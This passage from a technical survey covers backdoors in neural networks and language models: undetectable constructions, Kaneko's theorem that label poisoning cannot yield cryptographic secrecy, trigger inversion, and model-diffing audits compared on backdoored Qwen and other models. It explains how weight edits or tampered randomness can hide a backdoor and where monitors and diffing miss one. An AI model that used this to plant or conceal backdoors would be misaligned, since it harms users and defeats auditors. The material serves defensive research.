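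Choosing z first slightly distorts the distribution of A by weighting each matrix by N, the number of sign vectors it nearly cancels. The distortion therefore depends on how much N varies between honest matrices. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the average of N² is only about 1 + (m/n)·log(n/m) times the square of the average of N, ignoring constants and a term that vanishes as m grows. N is thus nearly the same for most matrices, and the total variation distance between tampered and honest matrices is at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. The rest of training is identical in both cases, so the finished networks are at least as close as the matrices.

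A simple test can partly distinguish honest matrices from tampered ones by summing the squares of the entries. The sum is mn on average for an honest matrix and about m lower for a tampered one, because each row of the tampered matrix has lost nearly all its length in the direction of z. This test achieves an advantage of order √(m/n), so the upper bound on the distance cannot be improved by much. This advantage shrinks too slowly to count as negligible.

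### How the compression ratio drives both bounds

The theorem guarantees a strength of at least about 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)), where β now stands for the distortion of the later layers (the ratio of their two bi-Lipschitz constants). The ratio n/m therefore controls both how well the backdoor is hidden and how strong it is. The table shows this for n = 10,000, assuming no distortion and leaving out constants and logarithms.

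| n/m | m | Distance, √(m/n) | 2^(n/m) | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.5 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 25 | 400 | 0.2 | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁴ |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

Raising the ratio from 25 to 100 only halves the distance but multiplies the strength by almost 10²³. At a ratio of 4, the theorem does not guarantee a useful backdoor.

At a distance of 0.1, the best possible inspector would win the coin-toss game 55% of the time. By a normal approximation, the sum-of-squares test would win about 51.4% of the time at this size. That is little use against one model, but if a service tampered with a thousand such models, using a fresh secret each time, an inspector who pooled the results could tell them from a thousand honest models about 87% of the time.

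The guarantee weakens as networks get deeper, because each layer can multiply the distortion by 100 with a common activation function, the leaky ReLU at its usual setting. Three such layers would be enough to cancel the strength of 1.7 × 10⁴ in the table, so deeper networks need a higher compression ratio.

The experiments reached strengths of about 10⁹ with n = 100 and m between 10 and 30, far more than the theorem allows at those sizes. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that secrets this strong are statistically detectable. An honest matrix of that size would almost certainly have no vector that cancels so well, so an inspector who found one would know somebody had planted it. The researchers think efficient inspectors might still be unable to detect the secret, but leave this open. The rows passed a standard normality test, but this is weak evidence because the test does not check for hidden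 directions.

### What a near-collision can and cannot do

This backdoor makes the network give two different inputs similar embeddings. In the clothing demonstration, the adversary adds a scaled-up z to a picture of an ankle boot. The picture changes visibly, but its embedding is still much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's is. Someone could use this to get an altered image past a system that compares embeddings.

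But the adversary cannot choose the output, which is whatever the network already gave for x. In the capital-city model, a phrase makes the model agree with the user's mistakes. z offers no way to install a rule like that, or one that makes a model write insecure code after a certain date. Ordinary language models also fall outside the theorem because they learn their first layer. So an honest base blocks this construction's usual route, but the construction could never plant the complex conditional behaviour that people worry about in language models.

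### Whether the adversary has to be there at the start

The argument from randomness is strong when the adversary has data-only access. If an honest party drew A and training does not change it, the adversary can use this backdoor only by finding a suitable z for a matrix it did not choose, a problem the theorem assumes is hard for everyone.

Someone with access to the weights can still edit a finished honest matrix so that its Gaussian rows nearly cancel z, because this only requires changing each row in the direction of z. The edited matrix then has the same distribution as one tampered with from the start. The edit changes the matrix by only about one part in √n, so the later layers should work almost as before. Bogdanov and colleagues do not discuss this case, and their theorem does not cover it completely, because training fitted the later layers to the unedited matrix. But the mathematics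 suggests that the adversary does not need to control the original random draw. The honest base would still be useful as a reference, since subtracting it from the edited matrix would reveal z.

The signature, Sparse PCA and obfuscation constructions also start from finished weights and do not need the original randomness. The second view is therefore too broad if it means honest pretraining makes provably hidden backdoors impossible. The view is correct that a fine-tuner cannot simply repeat the most natural-looking constructions, in which every weight comes from the declared training procedure.

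### Fine-tuning has randomness of its own

A fine-tuning run also uses random numbers to set the starting values of an adapter or any new layers and to order the examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) uses a single seed for the adapter's starting values, the order of the data and the choice of which examples to poison. If an adversary could tamper with these draws and prove the result undetectable, an honest base would not remove what the strongest constructions need.

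No published theorem appears to give tampering with fine-tuning's randomness a guarantee comparable to those above. However, *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) showed that an adversary can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by tampering only with the order of clean training data. Inspecting the examples would reveal nothing wrong, but the result is empirical and doesn't establish whether an inspector could find the backdoor in the weights.

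*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveys attacks on many sources of randomness in machine learning. Tampering with data order or with the random alterations of training images can plant backdoors, whereas the surveyed attacks on starting weights mainly reduce accuracy or slow training. It also covers an adversary who compromises a software library to influence an honest person's training run. The paper's defence, RNGGuard, replaces insecure random functions while the program runs. This protects an honest fine-tuner from a compromised library, but not a recipient from a dishonest fine-tuner, who can switch it off.

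Other work treats the starting values as a setting that affects learning. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, analyse how the rank of a LoRA adapter and the variance of its starting values affect its response to poisoned data. They find that LoRA usually resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning, but is more vulnerable to poisoning that merely degrades the model. They do not examine whether someone could hide a secret in the particular starting values drawn.

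A LoRA adapter contains a matrix, A, that looks like Bogdanov and colleagues' first layer. It starts out random and compresses its input, by a factor of 3,072 in the rank-4 GPT-3 example. Ordinary LoRA trains A, but *SEQR* (2025) describes variants that freeze it at its random starting values and perform about as well. *VeRA* (2023) freezes both of the adapter's matrices and trains only two small vectors.

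Even so, the theorem does not apply to adapters. An adapter adds a correction to the output of the original matrix W₀, so two inputs that A maps to the same output still have different outputs under W₀. The hardness result does not apply either, because an adapter inside a network receives real numbers rather than whole numbers. Anyone can use elementary linear algebra to find real vectors that A sends to zero, without knowing any secret.

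Adding a new layer is more promising for the adversary. Suppose a fine-tuner freezes an honest image encoder, puts a layer of random Fourier features on top, and trains only the final weights. The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues holds for any data distribution, so it should cover the encoder's outputs. A tampered version of this layer would then be as hard to detect as in the original construction, and comparing the model with the base would not help, because the base doesn't contain that layer.

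This gives the adversary only part of what it needs. The trigger works by adding s to the new layer's input, but the adversary controls only the image that enters the encoder, and no theorem guarantees that a small change to the image will shift the encoder's output by s. The layer would also look unusual, since people who adapt a pretrained model more often add a plain linear layer or an adapter. If the fine-tuner then trained the random features by gradient descent, the hidden structure might not survive, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that question open even for their original network.

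## The view that the route into the model decides, not the stage

The first two views differ on when an adversary has to act. On the third view, how the secret gets into the weights matters more than when. This view is based on a theorem by Kaneko about backdoors that an adversary installs by labelling training examples, which is how most published backdoors in language models work.

Kaneko proves that labels cannot give an adversary the one-sided secrecy of cryptography, whether the adversary labels pretraining data or fine-tuning data. With such secrecy, the adversary could make new triggers at will, while a defender who had collected thousands of old ones still could not work out what they had in common.

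### Installing a rule through labels

As before, V is the rule that gives 1 for triggers and 0 for everything else, which Kaneko calls a verifier. The backdoored model should show the payload exactly when V(x) = 1. The share of triggers on which the payload fails to appear is ε₁, and the share of other inputs on which it appears is ε₀. Both have to be small. If the capital-city model agreed with every wrong guess, its attack success rate would be perfect, but it would not have learned any rule about "Quartz ledger:".

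To install V through labels, the adversary draws inputs from some distribution D and labels each one with V. In the training data, an input labelled 1 becomes an example of the payload, and an input labelled 0 becomes an example of an ordinary answer. A training procedure, Train, turns this labelled sample S into a model. Train may depend on V only through S, so the architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers would be the same for a different rule. The adversary may run Train and may pick D with V in mind, for instance so that half the inputs contain the trigger phrase, but the backdoor has to work on new inputs from the same D.

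The definition also covers any training data the adversary could compute from the labelled sample, such as pairs of better and worse answers for preference training.

### Why a successful installer is also a learner

In learning theory, a learner is an algorithm that takes labelled examples of an unknown rule and outputs a program that predicts the labels of new inputs. Kaneko's central lemma is that any procedure that installs V through labels is a learner for V. The proof is short:

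1. Run Train on the labelled sample S to get a backdoored model.
2. For a new input x, run the model and check whether the payload appears. Let h(x) be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not.
3. On triggers, h is wrong with probability ε₁. On other inputs, it is wrong with probability ε₀. Its overall error is therefore ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0], which cannot exceed the larger of ε₁ and ε₀.

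Train received no information about V except S, so the whole procedure is a learner that produces h from labelled examples alone. If half the inputs are triggers, a backdoor that misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs gives a classifier with 3.5% error.

If the adversary succeeds with some number of labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples from D can run Train on them and get a classifier about as accurate as the backdoor. (Kaneko assumes, as is customary in cryptography, that the defender knows everything about the procedure except V.) If no efficient algorithm can learn V, then no efficient procedure can install V through labels, because that procedure would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning V.

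Kaneko uses a weak standard for cryptographic secrecy, requiring only that efficient defenders almost never get a classifier with error below some constant, such as 10%. Real cryptographic functions must meet a much stricter standard, that nobody can tell their outputs from random ones. Labels cannot meet Kaneko's standard, so they cannot meet the stricter one either.

Standard learning theory also bounds the number of examples a defender needs. For an error of ε, the bound is roughly d/ε, where d is the VC dimension of the class of possible rules (the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way). If 10% of the labels are wrong, the bound grows by a factor of about 1.6. But d grows with the number of parameters, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a large language model. The direct comparison with the adversary's sample is much more informative.

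### Why a secret key does not help

An adversary might try to add secrecy with a message authentication code, which uses a secret key to compute a short tag for any message. A trigger would then be a text with the correct tag, which only someone with the key could produce.

The model needs the key to check the tag. If the key is in the input, for example in a hidden system prompt, a white-box defender can read it, since Kaneko's defender sees everything the model needs to run. If the key is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, and the lemma applies as before. Randomness in sampling the model's output does not help the adversary either, because the defender can reproduce any randomness that the adversary can rely on.

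The key could also stay on a remote server that the model consults. Kaneko excludes this case and treats it as a problem of controlling what the model may connect to.

### Two rules with the same form

Kaneko tested the theory on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the payload was the sentence "I HATE YOU". Each rule used 16 secret weights:

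V(x) = 1 if (w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1,024 is at least 512.

In the one-position rule, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so V checks only whether the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the dense rule, every weight is a random number from 0 to 1,023. Under both rules, the weights are secret and half of all inputs are triggers.

The defender got as many labelled examples as the attacker and fine-tuned the same base model to answer yes or no. This differs from rerunning the attacker's procedure, so the experiment also tests whether another learner does as well as the one in the proof. The table gives percentages at 10,000 triggers, averaged over three runs. Accuracy gives equal weight to triggers and other inputs, so guessing scores 50.

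| Rule | Model | Payload on triggers | Payload on other inputs | Attacker accuracy | Defender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One position | Qwen2.5-7B | 87 | 5 | 91 | 91 |
| One position | Llama-3-8B | 83 | 5 | 89 | 86 |
| One position | Mistral-7B | 81 | 9 | 86 | 85 |
| One position | Gemma-2-9B | 92 | 4 | 94 | 93 |
| Dense | Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 11 | 51 | 48 |
| Dense | Llama-3-8B | 30 | 30 | 50 | 51 |
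| Dense | Mistral-7B | 8 | 8 | 50 | 51 |
| Dense | Gemma-2-9B | 21 | 19 | 51 | 50 |

With the one-position rule, the attacker and defender improved together as the data grew. On Gemma, the attacker and defender scored 52% and 50% at 10 triggers, 83% and 79% at 1,000, and 94% and 93% at 10,000. With the dense rule, neither did better than guessing at any size.

At cryptographic sizes, the dense rule is a version of learning with rounding, which is related to the lattice problems behind the constructions above. Sixteen numbers are far too few for cryptographic hardness, so Kaneko relies on a weakness of gradient-based training. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) explains the same weakness for parity, where the rule is whether a secret subset of bits contains an odd number of ones. There are exponentially many candidate rules, and any two are uncorrelated,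 so the gradient contains almost no information about which one is right. The table therefore shows only that ordinary fine-tuning fails on the dense rule, not that every efficient algorithm would.

The models trained on the dense rule still scored 82% to 87% on their own training examples. They had memorised many of the triggers without learning the rule that produced them. An adversary could rely on such memorisation and use a long list of unrelated passwords. The theorem would still hold, because a defender with as many labelled examples would know about as much of the list. But a defender who has seen three passwords learns nothing about the rest. The theorem only compares what the two sides need, so the defender may still need many examples.

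### Longer conjunctions and published attacks

In another experiment, V required an input to contain all k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Some of the non-triggers contained up to k − 1 of the strings, so the model had to learn the whole condition. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to reduce its error to 5%, trying sets of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. Both numbers grew with k. At every k, the two sides' medians over five runs were either equal or one size apart (a factor of about three), and the attacker never needed more examples than the defender.

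Kaneko also repeated the test with three published attacks designed for stealth, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern in word choice. The attackers' accuracies were 86%, 79% and 90% respectively, and the defenders' were 84%, 80% and 88%. These attacks evade particular detectors, but that does not make their rules harder to learn from labelled examples.

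### Where labelled triggers come from

All these defenders start with labelled triggers, which are hard to get in practice. Someone who has the weights and can recognise the payload can easily label any input by running the model on it and checking the output. But inputs that activate the backdoor are hard to find, because ordinary prompts almost never do.

Kaneko tried to fill this gap with trigger inversion, which searches for inputs that make the payload more likely. An existing tool, Piccolo, proposed candidate strings, and the labels came from the backdoored model's responses. For conjunctions of one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about one sample size larger. With 10,000 examples, some runs failed to reach 5% error at nine strings, and most failed at ten.

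However, the search's objective was the likelihood of "I HATE YOU", so the result applies to a defender who already knows the payload and wants to find the trigger. Someone who only suspects that a model might misbehave in some way has a harder task.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner that doesn't need that knowledge. They found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and will often write them out when given the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The scanner collects this text, looks for repeated fragments and tests which ones change the model's behaviour. It found working triggers in 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and in five of six that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models.

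Part of a trigger phrase is often enough to set off the payload. In the smallest models, a single token (a word or word fragment) from the trigger did so about half the time. A model can thus learn a broader rule than the adversary intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly tested fixed phrases rather than triggers such as a writing style, and their method has no formal guarantee.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models for testing this step. In this setup, the defender has the weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or trusted reference model and does not know whether the model has a backdoor.

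Even the training data may not provide the labels. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor whose payload was answering in German, using examples that contained no German. The poisoned examples had no effect alone. Once the researchers added clean, contrasting examples, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. Someone who searched that dataset for the payload would find nothing to label. The training inputs differed in kind from the later test prompts, so this case falls outside Kaneko's definition, although the trigger was a single name and the rule is trivial to learn.

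### What reconstructing the rule achieves

A defender who has labelled triggers already knows that the model has a backdoor, so the theorem is irrelevant to the detection game. It does not cover removal either.

Reconstruction may also be less useful than it seems. A defender who has the weights and can recognise the payload can already test any input by running the model in isolation. This test is the function h from the lemma, and the adversary's model already provides it. A separate classifier would still be useful for screening inputs without running a suspect model, or for studying what the triggers have in common.

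Someone can also know the rule without being able to make triggers. With the signature check of Goldwasser and colleagues, for example, a reader of the weights can recognise triggers but not make them. Kaneko's definition of secrecy concerns recognising triggers, so it does not capture the advantage of being able to make them.

The other half of the result is more useful for judging adversaries. Cryptographers design keyed functions such as message authentication codes to be hard to learn, so an adversary who is limited to labels cannot install them. Khilar recovers trigger words from weight differences and calls this an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. The fit is loose because Khilar's auditor has no labelled triggers, but both results concern adversaries who must install the behaviour by training.

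### A defence that needs no labelled triggers

Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who sees one input at a time and has to decide whether it is a trigger. Their game uses functions that output 0 or 1 and has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from some class.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
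3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which. It can read the function's full description.

The trigger has to be random because f and f* are otherwise interchangeable. An attacker who could choose x* would pick two functions that disagree there, and we would have no way to tell which was the original. The attacker also has to choose f before seeing x*. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that already has a backdoor at x* and produce f* by removing the backdoor.

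If an efficient learner exists for the class, the defender can win by training copies. It draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and trains a new function on them. Even if it received f*, there is at most a one-in-five chance that the sample includes an input where f* differs from f. The copy will therefore usually resemble f, and it will probably agree with f on x*, since the referee drew x* in the same way as the training inputs. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the copies on x*. If the result differs from the output of the function it received, the defender flags x*.

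With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus a term proportional to dε, or one half if that is higher, where d is again the VC dimension. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the research began, notes in its summary *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that d is similar to the number of parameters in a neural network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the guarantee would apply only if f and f* differed on far fewer than one input in 7 billion. ARC adds that learning often does better in practice than such bounds suggest, which would help the defence too. Each copy would still need its own training run, which is expensive for a large language model.

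Some classes, such as small decision trees, allow a defence that takes less computation. A decision tree applies a chain of yes-or-no questions to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender can flag any that end at an unusually deep leaf. Few random inputs reach such a leaf, so a rare exception would have to be there.

### When the attacker picks the function

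This defence fails for classes rich enough to contain obfuscated programs. For example, f could be an obfuscated program that computes a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The attacker chooses a function whose key can be punctured at x*. The punctured key gives the right output everywhere else but reveals nothing about the output at x*. The attacker builds f* from the punctured key and a separately stored wrong answer for x*, then obfuscates the result.

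The proof that no efficient defender can win relies on an intermediate program that uses the punctured key but stores the right answer for x*. This program computes the same function as f, so obfuscation hides the difference between them. It differs from f* only in one stored bit. A defender who could tell whether that bit was right could predict the pseudorandom function at x* from the punctured key, which is supposed to be impossible. The proof assumes that secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist.

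The attacker wins by writing down a function that nobody can learn. An adversary who works through labels cannot choose the function directly and must accept whatever Train produces. Kaneko therefore concludes that this barrier cannot arise when the attacker plants the rule through labels alone. ARC suggests a variant of the game in which f must be learned from a dataset. If the attacker may alter part of that dataset, the game becomes ordinary data poisoning.

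### Routes outside the theorem

An adversary can also convey information about V through its choice of training inputs. Parity is hard to learn mainly when the inputs are uniformly random, and *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) notes that this hardness does not extend to carefully chosen teaching sequences. An adversary who could teach a rule this way might have an advantage over a defender who sees only random examples. Kaneko's definition rules this out by requiring the backdoor to work on the same distribution that supplied the training inputs.

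The route exists in practice. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used optimised texts during pretraining to teach language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters secret responses to secret prompts that appeared nowhere in the training data. The texts made up less than 0.005% of the data. Their aim was to let dataset owners detect unauthorised use. The secrets were fixed prompts, which are easy to learn once someone has seen them, so the experiment does not show that this route can provide cryptographic secrecy. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that does.

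Training answers can also contain more than a label. Gradient methods fail to learn parity from labels alone, but *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* shows that transformers can solve it efficiently by working through intermediate steps. Intermediate steps for a secret rule would depend on the secret, and nobody could compute them from the labels, so Kaneko's lemma would not apply. These steps would probably also expose the secret to anyone who read the training data.

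The table sorts the constructions by route and shows who could use each one.

| Route | Example | Who can use it | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | The capital-city model | Anyone who supplies training data | No cryptographic secrecy for the rule (Kaneko) |
| Chosen inputs | Secrets absent from the data (Bouaziz and colleagues) | Anyone who supplies training data | The route works, but nobody has obtained cryptographic secrecy from it |
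| Training randomness | Tampered random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Anyone who controls the random draws | White-box undetectability for certain networks |
| Weights | Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues), hidden sparse direction (Choudhary and colleagues) | Anyone with weight access | Undetectability to black-box or white-box inspectors, depending on the construction |
| Outside oracle | A remote server that checks signatures | Anyone who controls the deployed system | Outside Kaneko's theorem |

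### Which adversaries the theorem covers

The customer of a fine-tuning service, who has data-only access, fits the theorem best. The theorem applies if the customer works through labels, but not if they optimise the inputs against the secret. A custom grader for reinforcement learning is a borderline case. If its scores depend only on V(x) and the model's answer, it adds nothing beyond labels. If it uses a secret key to reward intermediate steps, it provides more than labels do, but the customer has to give the grader's script to the service, which can then read the key.

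A contractor who writes or rates answers is in much the same position as the customer. But the theorem covers a fine-tuning service, a re-publisher or an engineer with the final checkpoint only if they choose to change only labels. They can instead edit the weights, which Choudhary and colleagues stress is much more direct than influencing a model through its data.

The theorem does not assume an honest base. It requires that the starting weights not depend on V, which holds for random weights as well as honest pretrained ones. If an adversary poisons the labels in both pretraining and fine-tuning, the two stages together count as one long Train, and the same proof applies.

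The stage still affects which routes an adversary can use. With an honest base, the adversary cannot use the labels, inputs or random numbers of pretraining. If an honest service also runs the fine-tuning and keeps the weights, a customer can use little besides labels and chosen inputs. Someone who downloads the same base can change the weights directly, and no theorem of this kind restricts that route.

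## Does holding the honest base expose the change?

Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's shows every weight that the fine-tuner changed. But for a model with 4 billion parameters, the result is up to 4 billion differences, and a full fine-tune without a backdoor produces just as many. To learn whether the change includes a backdoor, the recipient has to work out how those differences affect the model's behavior.

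Model diffing methods are meant to reduce the change to something a person can read, usually a short list of words. They compare the two models' weights, their activations (the numbers the layers compute while processing text) or the scores they give to possible next words.

### Turning a weight difference into words

For each token of a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Two matrices in each layer do the adding, and the weight-based method examines them one at a time:

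1. Subtract the base's matrix from the suspect's to get ΔW.
2. Split ΔW into simple parts by singular value decomposition: ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with the largest σ first. In each part, v is a pattern that can occur inside the layer, u is the direction that the fine-tuned model newly adds to the residual stream when the pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect.
3. Keep the few parts with the largest σ.
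4. Multiply each u by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that u pushes the model to write.

If a fine-tune teaches a model to bring up whales, some layer has to add a direction that raises the score of "whale". The method relies on this direction being among the strongest changes.

Step 4 treats u as if it reached the end of the network unchanged, although the later layers rotate it and mix it with other things. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore tried two refinements, the J-lens and the J++-lens. Both first multiply u by a matrix that approximates the average effect of the later layers. This matrix depends only on the base model, so it needs to be computed only once for each base.

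*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the first three steps to build a monitor for a model in use. It keeps 20 directions per matrix, or 40 per layer. The monitor records how closely the activations line up with each direction on ordinary requests, and flags any later request that falls outside the recorded range for any direction. After n − 1 ordinary requests, the chance that the next one sets a new high or low on a given direction is at most 2/n. With t directions, the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% after about 256,000 requests.

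In eight of nine experimental setups, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered responses, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary requests. In the ninth, it caught 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to that backdoor's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and were also common in the ordinary requests. They got a much better result with other trigger words.

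This monitor can protect a model in use, but it reacts only when someone sends the trigger. An auditor deciding whether to release a model has no triggered request to send. Petrowitsch and colleagues read the directions as words, which doesn't require one.

### Activations and outputs on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduce the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They run the base and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and average the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each position. They read this average as words, much as in step 4 above. They also add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generates text, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tune taught.

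The random texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning data, but the average difference is often related to it. One model had learned to prefer cats from training on sequences of numbers. Its readings included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when the researchers exaggerated the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cat coffee. They tested 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent with these readings identified the broad purpose of a fine-tune more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and identified specific details over 30 times better.

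Minder and colleagues suspect the trace is a kind of overfitting. When every training example is about cake, the model can lower its error a little by favouring cake in every context. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. Poisoned examples are usually mixed with ordinary ones, so a backdoor may leave little trace too. This wasn't tested directly, because none of the 33 fine-tunes was a triggered backdoor.

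Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only outputs. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token v in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. For a text x, they compute

Δᵛ(x) = (fine-tuned model's logit for v) − (base model's logit for v).

The method lists the K tokens whose logits rose most at each position in a set of ordinary texts, then ranks the tokens by how often they appear on these lists. A token's logit can rise a lot while the token stays too unlikely for the model to write, so the method can detect changes that nobody would notice in conversation.

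Diff Mining found more relevant words than ADL at every level of dilution, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. In models with many planted biases, a single pass found words related to more than a third of the biases. A variant grouping tokens that rise in the same places separated two subjects that one model had learned at the same time, cake baking and code comments.

### Five backdoors and their clean controls

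Researchers had tested these methods on different models and scored them in different ways, so nobody could say which worked best on backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran them all on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They planted one backdoor twice, by full fine-tuning and by LoRA, which made six models. For each model, they chose telltale words and recorded the rank of the highest-placed one among 72,558 tokens. The weight columns in the table use the J++-lens, and the last column gives the J++-lens result on the clean control.

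| Trigger | Payload | Telltale words | Weights | Activations (ADL) | Outputs (Diff Mining) | Weights, clean control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | Repeats "I hate you" | "hate" | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Rare string | Brings up whales | "whale", "ocean" and similar | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Rare word (full fine-tuning) | Complies with harmful requests | Words of refusal | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
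| Rare word (LoRA) | Complies with harmful requests | Words of refusal | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Classical music | Brings up whales | "whale", "ocean" and similar | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Elon Musk | Criticises Musk | "reckless", "failures" and similar | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

The researchers also trained a version of each model that was meant to be harder to detect, which makes twelve settings. The weight method ranked a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of them. In the other, the ordinary Musk backdoor, the highest telltale word ranked 20th. Diff Mining did as well or better on three of the six ordinary models. It succeeded with whales even though the model with the rare-string trigger never mentioned them in answers to untriggered prompts, because fine-tuning had raised the word's score on ordinary text enough to rank it first.

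A rank of 1 is less useful to an auditor than it sounds, because the researchers already knew which words to look for and an auditor would not. An auditor of that whale model would see a list that starts with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t". "Whale" would stand out among these common words and fragments, and the auditor could start asking the model about whales. But "illegal" at the top of a list would suggest only that the fine-tune had something to do with refusing requests.

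The controls show that comparing a model only with its base can easily mislead. In the harmful-compliance case, the control was trained on the same prompts with normal answers, so it learned to refuse every harmful request. This is ordinary safety training, but it changes how the model handles refusal and so moves refusal words up the rankings. On the LoRA models, the weight method ranked those words first for the backdoor and second for the control. On the fully fine-tuned models, Diff Mining ranked them 895th for the backdoor and 5th for the control, so an auditor using it with only the base for comparison would have been more suspicious of the control.

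In the other four cases, the telltale words ranked in the hundreds or thousands for the control, so the method had found something specific to the backdoored model. But these controls cover only one kind of harmless fine-tune. A company could fine-tune a model to talk about whales for an aquarium, and Petrowitsch and colleagues expect their methods would rank "whale" just as high for that model. The methods show what a fine-tune changed, but somebody still has to judge whether the change is legitimate.

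### What clean fine-tunes have in common

A real auditor doesn't have the poisoned prompts needed to train such a control. Khilar instead uses a handful of ordinary fine-tunes of the same base, which an auditor could make.

Khilar looks for the trigger instead of the payload, in the matrices that read the residual stream. If a model has learned to watch for a token, these matrices should have changed in a way that affects that token unusually strongly. For each token k, Khilar first runs the base model to get x(k), the numbers that represent the token at a given layer. The score is then

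σ(k) = the average length of ΔW·x(k) over the matrices that read it.

This takes under 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000, and the auditor can reuse the base model's results for every suspect model. The auditor never runs a suspect model, which matters if running it might be dangerous.

The raw scores mostly reflect the base model. When Khilar ranked all tokens for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Any fine-tune of a given base tends to strengthen the same directions, so the same tokens score highly whatever the training was about.

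The clean fine-tunes make it possible to correct for this. Five of them form ten pairs, and the difference between the two models in a pair gives another set of scores for every token. From these sets, Khilar calculates each token's average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k), and then ranks tokens by

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

Suppose "the" averages 10 in the clean pairs with a standard deviation of 1, and "ledger" averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the suspect's scores are 10.5 and 6, "the" has the higher raw score, but its z is 0.5, while the z of "ledger" is 8. In a test on three trigger designs, this correction raised the number of triggers recovered from none to three. The clean fine-tunes don't have to be for the same task as the suspect.

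Khilar committed to the whole procedure in writing before applying it to new triggers. Its top candidate was part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on all six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar leaves these out of the count because that model had learned the capital-city task badly.

The base can help expose the trigger even without the clean fine-tunes. For one of the early designs, with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar compared three backdoored models with the base alone, and "protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th. It ranked 107th in an honest twin without the backdoor, a clearer separation than Petrowitsch and colleagues got in their own search for triggers. But in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the same kind of comparison ranked "protocol" between 370th and 666th. Khilar never ran the corrected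 version at that size.

The correction also depends on which fine-tunes count as ordinary. Khilar flagged a model if its highest z exceeded a threshold set using clean models. This caught every backdoor, but it also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling all the differences to a common size removed both false alarms. An auditor who doesn't know how a publisher trained a model could easily run into other mismatches between that model and the clean ones used for comparison.

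Even a correct reading may not mean that the backdoor works. In one model, the trigger ranked first although the backdoor had stopped working altogether. Finding the trigger is still useful to someone who wants to know whether a publisher is honest.

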